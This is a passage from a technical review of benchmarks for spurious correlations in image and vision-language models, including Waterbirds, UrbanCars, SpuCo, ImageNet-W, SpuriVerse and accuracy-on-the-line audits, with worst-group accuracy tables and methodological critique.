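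Suppose a car's shape agrees with its label 90% of the time, the background 95% and the object 85%. Their weights are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. The table shows the effect of removing the object's influence during training.

| Image | With all three features | Without the object |
|---|---|---|
| Only background misleads | 2.20 + 1.73 − 2.94 = 0.99, correct | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, wrong |
| Both cues mislead | 2.20 − 1.73 − 2.94 = −2.47, wrong | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, wrong |

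The background's weight hasn't changed. In the first row, the object had been helping to outweigh the misleading background, and it no longer does. In the second row, the prediction is still wrong but by a smaller margin. Alavi proves that in this model, removing another cue can lower accuracy in some groups but never in the worst one.

The results on UrbanCars fit this account. Group DRO with background labels reached 69.1% accuracy on images where only the object was misleading, compared with 86.4% for ERM. On images where both cues were misleading, it reached 39.5%, compared with 28.4% for ERM. The gap for one cue can therefore grow even when accuracy improves on the hardest images.

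Alavi tested the account on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. Randomizing the backgrounds in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomizing both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

The side effect was much larger on small photographs of cats and dogs with four drawn cues. Removing a helpful cue while another still misled the network lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. The network had no pretraining and could reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone, so it depended more on the cues. Accuracy was predicted to stay the same in groups whose misleading cues had all been neutralized, but it fell by 8.5 points. Alavi attributes this drop to animals that the network could recognise only with help from the cues.

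### Cues that take longer to learn

Waterbirds and CelebA may also be too easy for methods that guess the groups from an early model's mistakes. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, argue that both have only two classes and one easily learned cue. They built SpuCoMNIST, in which the cue is the colour of a digit's background. The documentation for SpuCo, their software package, lists settings for the strength and variability of the colour, the share of wrong labels and the share of corrupted digits. Faint or variable colours are harder to learn than strong, uniform ones, and methods that infer groups struggled to find the subtler cues.

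The same paper tests how much Waterbirds scores depend on pretraining. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method on Waterbirds | Pretrained network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1% | 23.5% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 15.7% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 50.7% |
| DFR | 90.6% | 50.8% |

Without pretraining, even the better methods are only slightly more accurate on the worst group than a coin toss. This supports the earlier explanation that DFR scores high on Waterbirds and low on Colored MNIST because retraining the last layer works only if the network already has useful features.

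A revised version of the work, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023), uses a dataset called SpuCoSun to isolate the effect of how quickly a model learns the spurious cue. The task is to classify photographs of places, and the cue is an object made by an image generator. Each class has one kind of object in the fast version, such as golf balls for recreational places, and three kinds in the slow version, such as basketballs, golf balls and tennis balls. Matching images in the two versions differ only in the object.

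The next table shows worst-group accuracy. SPARE clusters the examples in each class by an early model's outputs and samples from small clusters more often. EIIL tries to split the data into parts on which an early model behaves as differently as possible.

| Method | How it gets groups | Fast cue | Slow cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Does not use them | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | Infers them | 63.5% | 55.8% |
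| SPARE | Infers them | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | Infers them | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group DRO | Training labels | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| Group balancing | Training labels | 64.4% | 69.9% |

The slow cue harms ERM less, but it harms JTT and SPARE more. Early in training, the network partly uses the place itself, so its outputs separate the groups less clearly. LfF failed for a similar reason on digits with weak colour cues. Joshi and colleagues conclude that group-inference methods in general struggle with slow cues, but EIIL did not get worse with the slow cue.

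SpuCoSun controls how quickly models learn the cue well, but its objects are artificial. SpuCoAnimals uses more natural images, selected from ImageNet. Its four classes are waterbirds, landbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The birds' backgrounds are water or land, and the dogs' are indoors or outdoors. In each class, the common background is 20 times as frequent as the rare one. The animals were photographed in these scenes, but the dataset's builders chose the ratio, so the dataset falls between constructed and natural.

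Scores on SpuCoAnimals vary greatly between studies. Joshi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.0% for ERM, 67.1% for Group DRO and 69.9% for group balancing. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) reports 8.3%, 36.7% and 41.1% for the same methods. The methods rank in the same order, but each score is about 30 points lower. Pretraining could explain much of the difference, since Joshi and colleagues started from a network trained on images and captions.

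### Whether the rankings hold

Alavi ran eight existing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, UrbanCars and the two hard Spawrious datasets, so we can directly compare how the methods rank on each. The table shows worst-group accuracy. ShortcutProbe uses mistakes on validation data to find features that mislead the model, then retrains the last layer to rely on them less.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
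|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1% | 44.8% | 20.0% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| EIIL | 76.8% | 44.4% | 25.1% | 50.5% | 29.9% |
| SPARE | 76.4% | 45.4% | 22.9% | 49.7% | 24.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 82.4% | 88.5% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 49.8% | 71.2% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
| IRM | 77.1% | 34.3% | 66.7% | 47.0% | 35.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 87.6% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |

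DFR and Group DRO are among the top three methods on every dataset, while the rankings of the other methods vary more. ShortcutProbe gains 38 points over ERM on CelebA and 68 on UrbanCars, but nothing on Spawrious, probably because of differences in the validation data. UrbanCars has a balanced validation set, and CelebA's contains at least some blond men. Spawrious has no official validation set, so Alavi held out some of the training images, which include no examples of the combinations in the test set.

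The next table gives Spearman's rank correlation with CelebA for Alavi's eight methods and for the nine that Joshi and colleagues tested, including ERM. The correlation shows whether the newer designs better predict how methods rank on natural data.

| Benchmark compared with CelebA | Joshi and colleagues | Alavi |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| UrbanCars | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| SpuCoSun, slow cue | 0.64 | |
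| SpuCoAnimals | 0.73 | |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | | 0.83 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | | 0.38 |

In both studies, the ranking of methods on UrbanCars predicts their ranking on CelebA about as well as the Waterbirds ranking does. The two Spawrious datasets come from the same generator but differ widely in how well their rankings transfer, so realistic images alone are not enough to make a ranking transfer. With so few methods compared, most differences between these ranking correlations could be due to chance.

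UrbanCars looks like a better guide to results on SpuCoAnimals than Waterbirds does, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.53. Much of this gap comes from SPARE, which ranks first on Waterbirds but seventh of nine on SpuCoAnimals. Without SPARE, the correlation for Waterbirds rises to 0.83.

The two studies' results differ far more in the size of the effects. ERM's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars is 56.8% in Joshi and colleagues' tests and 20.0% in Alavi's. JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.5% in Joshi and colleagues' tests and 49.8% in Alavi's. Joshi and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for each method and chose among them using group labels. Alavi used the same optimizer settings for every method on a given dataset, with three random seeds and no tuning for individual methods. In Alavi's tests, only the methods that already used group labels could use them to choose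 when to stop training.

### When a method can reuse the builders' tools

Alavi's method, PEEL, replaces suspected cues in images and retrains a network on the edited images. It scored 94.0% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, higher than any of the eight existing methods. But this version needs exact edits, which are possible only because the builders assembled the images from separate parts. For example, PEEL can cut out a bird and paste it onto another scene from the same collection.

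Another version finds likely cues from the model's mistakes and can edit them with an image generator. The table compares its worst-group accuracy when the edits are exact and when they are generated.

| Dataset | ERM | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | Not available | 73.2% |
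| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | Not available | 46.5% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | Not available | 42.8% |

Generated edits still help on the four constructed datasets, but the scores on Waterbirds and UrbanCars are 14 and 22 points lower than with exact edits. On CelebA, generated edits give no gain. The method correctly identified gender as the cue, but the editor could not reliably change it without affecting the rest of the face. A high score with exact edits therefore depends partly on a tool that is not available for natural data.

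Automatic checking also adds a risk of wrong labels. In the version of Waterbirds with watermarks, Alavi deliberately let some edits change the bird to the other class without changing the label. When training randomized only the background, a 5% rate of these errors lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

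## Cues discovered in natural data

The benchmarks described so far all start with a cue that someone chose. Researchers can also start with a trained model's errors and look for the cue responsible. This way, they don't have to guess which cues matter, but they still have to show that the suspected cue caused the errors.

### The watermark on cartons

Many photographs of cartons in ImageNet's training set have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or someone to contact there. Li and colleagues, who also built UrbanCars, noticed that a standard network (ResNet-50) focused on this watermark when it identified cartons. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has the watermark, and the network recognises only 48% of them, compared with 76% of images across all 1,000 classes.

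A low score on one class could have many causes, so Li and colleagues ran a controlled test. They made ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark to every ImageNet validation image, then compared each model's accuracy on the original and watermarked images. The watermark lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points.

The rise in accuracy on cartons is better evidence that a model links watermarks to cartons than the fall in accuracy is. A watermark covers part of the picture, which could lower accuracy even in a model that had never learned this link, but covering part of a carton shouldn't make it easier to recognise. The table gives the changes in percentage points after adding the watermark.

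| Model | Training images | Accuracy, all classes | Probability of "carton", all classes | Accuracy, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 | +7.56 | +40 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | −6.2 | +0.82 | +34 |
| MAE | ImageNet | −3.5 | +0.43 | +30 |
| SWAG, new last layer | 3.6 billion images, then ImageNet | −4.9 | +0.19 | +8 |
| CLIP | Captioned web images | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 |

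CLIP loses 4.4 points overall although it hardly ever becomes more likely to answer "carton", so nearly all of its loss must have another cause, such as the obstruction. The large ViT and MAE models lose far less overall than ResNet-50 but gain almost as much on cartons, so they still use the cue much more than their overall drop suggests. The two models trained on much larger collections also gain on cartons, but less. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on cartons in LAION, a collection of web images used to train some versions of CLIP.

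ImageNet-W combines a natural correlation with a constructed test. Models learned the correlation from ordinary web photographs, where nobody had planned it. Each test image has an exact counterpart that differs only in the watermark, whereas CelebA has no such counterparts.

Few photographs outside ImageNet-W have such a watermark, so the drop of 26.7 points measures how sensitive the network is to the cue, not how often the cue causes errors in use. The carton scores are also imprecise, because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class and each image counts for two points. Li and colleagues treat an increase in the carton gain from 30 to 32 points as greater reliance on the watermark, but the difference is only one photograph.

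On ImageNet, Li and colleagues also tested several mitigation methods they had tried on UrbanCars. JTT and EIIL had reduced the largest gap on UrbanCars by at least 24 points when their first model was trained for one epoch. On ImageNet-W, neither reduced the overall drop, which was 26.4 points for JTT and 33.5 for EIIL, compared with 25.4 for ERM. Li and colleagues' own method, which edits known cues during training, had also worked well on UrbanCars, and it reduced the drop on ImageNet-W to 6.2 points.

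JTT's success on UrbanCars, a constructed benchmark, did not carry over to the natural watermark cue in ImageNet. The training also differed, since Li and colleagues trained the whole network on UrbanCars but only the last layer on ImageNet. The number of classes probably matters too, because with 1,000 classes, most of the mistakes that JTT upweights will be unrelated to watermarks. If very few training images of other objects have the watermark, JTT also has few relevant examples to upweight.

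### Turning errors into a benchmark

Li and colleagues found one cue by inspection. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, searched for many at once. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their training data are so large and varied that nobody can list the correlations in them, so the search started from errors:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
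2. The researchers asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious cue could explain. It proposed 1,717, and two members of the team kept 194 after checking them by hand.
3. For each of the 194, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the suspected cue and one without it.
4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked that the pictures matched.
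5. The team kept a cue if it lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models.

In one example, a model answers that the weather is rainy when someone is holding an umbrella, despite visible sunlight. The generated scenes are sunny with and without an umbrella, so a model that uses the light should answer correctly in both cases.

This left 124 cues, each with one original image and ten generated ones, for a total of 1,364 questions. As with ImageNet-W, the cue comes from natural data and the test is constructed, but here the whole scene is newly generated, so the two versions can differ in more than the cue.

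The last step is also less strict than it sounds. With ten pictures of each kind, a difference of 30 points is only three pictures. If a suspected cue has no effect and a model is right 60% of the time, the chance of a difference that large in the expected direction is about one in eight. With three models whose errors were independent, about a third of such cues would pass, or 65 of the 194 if none had an effect. Almost twice as many passed, so most of the cues are probably real, but some may not be.

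Some of the cues are not spurious correlations in the usual sense. The largest category (37% of the cues) is "visual predominance", where the model attends to the most prominent object and misses the one the question is about. Another category, visual resemblance, includes mistaking a mannequin for a person. Such errors may reflect poor perception rather than a correlation learned in training. Things that often appear together, such as ski poles and skiing, account for 33% of the cues and fit the definition better, but the researchers infer the correlation from the errors without measuring it in the training data.

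### Scores on the discovered cues

Yang, Lee and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on the original images, the generated images with the cue, and a random sample of ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Here are five of them:

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
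| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original images, and the best scored 35.0%. If the questions were merely hard, the models would score close to chance, so something must be biasing them towards wrong answers.

The gap between the first and last columns exaggerates the effect of the cues. GPT-4o had already got all the original images wrong, while the ordinary questions include the easy majority that it got right. Models tend to struggle with the same questions, so the other 14 would probably do worse than usual on GPT-4o's errors even without a cue. A fairer comparison would use GPT-4o errors that the team had not attributed to a cue.

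GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9% when the researchers told it to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points. Asking it to reason step by step, without that instruction, raised its accuracy on the original images to 25.0%. Even with the instruction about spurious features, the best of the three models tested this way reached only 51.6%.

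### Training on generated cues

The experiment most relevant to constructed benchmarks tested whether generated examples of some cues help with real examples of others. Yang, Lee and colleagues used about 80% of the cues for training and tuning and tested on the remaining 25 or so, repeating this with five different splits. The results below are for two models, on original images with unseen cues and on ordinary questions.

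| Further training on | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen cues | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen cues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original images with cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

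Training on generated images roughly doubled accuracy on real images with cues that the models had not seen in this training. Training on ordinary questions helped little or not at all, so further practice with the question format does not explain the gain. Something learned from constructed data can therefore transfer to natural data. The results do not show that a generated image is more useful than a real one, because there were ten times as many generated images as original ones.

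It is less clear what the models learned. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of avoiding shortcuts and using the whole scene. But every training example of a cue had a tempting wrong answer, as did every test question about an unseen cue, so a model could do well on both by learning to avoid the most obvious answer.

The losses of 17 and 14 points on ordinary questions fit that explanation, since the obvious answer is usually right. They also fit the researchers' view that the models lost some of the useful shortcuts they had relied on. Testing the retrained models on the matching scenes without the cue would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that had only learned to avoid obvious answers should get worse there.

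Adding ordinary questions to the training data gave a better compromise. Both models still gained about 30 points on unseen cues and lost only seven to nine on ordinary questions. This gain is better evidence of a real skill because the mixed training data discourages models from distrusting every obvious answer.

Yang, Lee and colleagues' result supports using constructed images as training material, but it doesn't show that rankings of mitigation methods transfer. They did not compare methods such as Group DRO and JTT, which assume a particular task and training set, so their result can't guide the choice of mitigation method.

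### Accuracy on the line

ImageNet-W and SpuriVerse start from errors that researchers could see. Many natural benchmarks instead start from a real change in the data, such as a new hospital or camera location, on the assumption that this change will expose reliance on spurious cues. Results on these benchmarks often look too good for that assumption to hold. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets for testing how well models handle new sources of data, and found that carefully tuned ERM did as well as the specialized methods on all seven.

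A second pattern points the same way: models that do better on new data from the training sources (the original data) usually also do better on the shifted data. Researchers call this accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues use a formal definition, in which every model f must satisfy

|Φ⁻¹(original accuracy of f) − a × Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy of f)| ≤ ε

Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. This spreads out scores near 100%, where small differences matter more. If ε is small, the models lie close to a straight line, which rises if a is positive and falls if a is negative. When it falls, the models that score highest on the original data score lowest after the shift.

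*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together across models even when a dataset doesn't test the spurious cue. Some researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that spurious correlations do little harm in practice. They reasoned that if models often relied on cues that stopped working, more datasets would show out-of-distribution accuracy falling as in-distribution accuracy rose.

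Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses the example of cows on grass and camels on sand. New photographs taken in another country with a different camera are a real distribution shift, but if they still show cows on grass, a network that classifies by the ground alone will do well on them.

### When a shift exposes a cue

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper from the same line of research, gives one condition for a useful test. The spurious correlation must either reverse in the shifted data or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. The original Colored MNIST shows why a small change is not enough. In training, colour matches the label 85% of the time on average and the digit's shape matches it 75% of the time. Suppose that one classifier uses only colour and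 another only shape:

| How often colour matches the label in the test | Accuracy using colour | Accuracy using shape |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, as in training | 85% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10%, as in the actual test | 10% | 75% |

When colour matches the label 80% of the time, the correlation has weakened, but the colour classifier still scores higher, so the test would rank the wrong model first. The ranking changes only when colour matches the label less than 75% of the time, which makes it less reliable than the core feature. The correlation does not have to reverse completely. The threshold is harder to calculate for networks that combine several features.

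How hard a reversed correlation makes a test also depends on the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that ordinary methods did badly on Colored MNIST when the correlation between colour and label was reversed only in the test data. Adding a training source with a weaker correlation in the same direction didn't solve the problem, but adding one with a reversed correlation brought the worst result much closer to the typical one. A natural benchmark with many sources could therefore contain a reversed correlation and still be an easy test, because the other sources have already made the cue unreliable during training.

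*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and proves that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. If out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy across models, that is therefore a warning sign that the benchmark does not test for this failure. An audit of datasets from DomainBed and WILDS found this pattern in all but a few. For future benchmarks, the paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the relation between cue and label.

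*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to medical data and found that specialized methods clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was extreme. In that case, ERM relied entirely on the correlation and did worse than chance when it was reversed. The specialized methods did better but remained far below a model trained without the added correlation. A tie between ERM and the specialized methods on unmodified data may therefore mean only that the data contained no spurious correlation for those methods to correct.

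Accuracy on the line is an imperfect test of a dataset because it also depends on the models. In another experiment on Colored MNIST, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the line rose when few training labels were wrong and fell when many were. It also reports that the line still rose on noisy data if training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong labels. An auditor who used only networks stopped early could reject a dataset that would expose the problem in networks trained for longer.

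The audit's criterion resembles Bell and colleagues' requirement that ERM fail on some groups, but it needs no group labels. It can therefore be used on natural datasets whose cues nobody has identified. For the same reason, a pass does not show which cue is responsible.

### Failures hidden by averages

To find failures that accuracy on the line can hide, Salaudeen and colleagues trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimizer to select a subset of these examples, of a given size, on which accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with accuracy on the original data. They checked each subset on models that were not used to select it.

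The next table lists the largest subsets in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. VLCS contains pictures of objects from different collections, PACS contains pictures of objects in different styles, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs.

| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest subset with a negative correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
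| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the shifted data but −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero among the examples that models misclassified most often, so general difficulty or random label errors would not explain the negative correlation. The negative correlation also held when the models used to choose the subset had different architectures from those used to check it.

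The 77% figure does not mean that a spurious cue affects 77% of the patients. An example that every model gets right adds the same amount to every model's score, so it hardly affects the correlation. A few examples on which better models do worse could therefore produce a negative correlation in a much larger subset.

A negative correlation can also arise without a spurious cue. In CivilComments, where few comments are toxic, a model can raise its overall accuracy by answering "not toxic" more often, and so miss more of the toxic comments. This explanation is less likely for the X-rays, because healthy patients made up a similar share of the subset (39%) and of all the shifted data (38%). One group of lung-lining conditions was more common in the subset (68% against 61%), but this is only weak evidence of what the cue is. Salaudeen and colleagues used AI models to describe what distinguished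 the subsets of ordinary photographs, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

A cue that helps a diagnostic model with most patients can still lead it to miss disease in others. Some researchers would not call such a correlation spurious if it still helps on average in new data, which is reasonable when average accuracy is the goal but less so for diagnosis.

Test data from a new hospital are more realistic than Waterbirds' images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. But half of the Waterbirds test images break the correlation between bird and background by design, whereas researchers who use natural data have to check whether any examples break the correlation. Without that check, a high score may mean that the model ignores the cue or that the cue still predicts the label.
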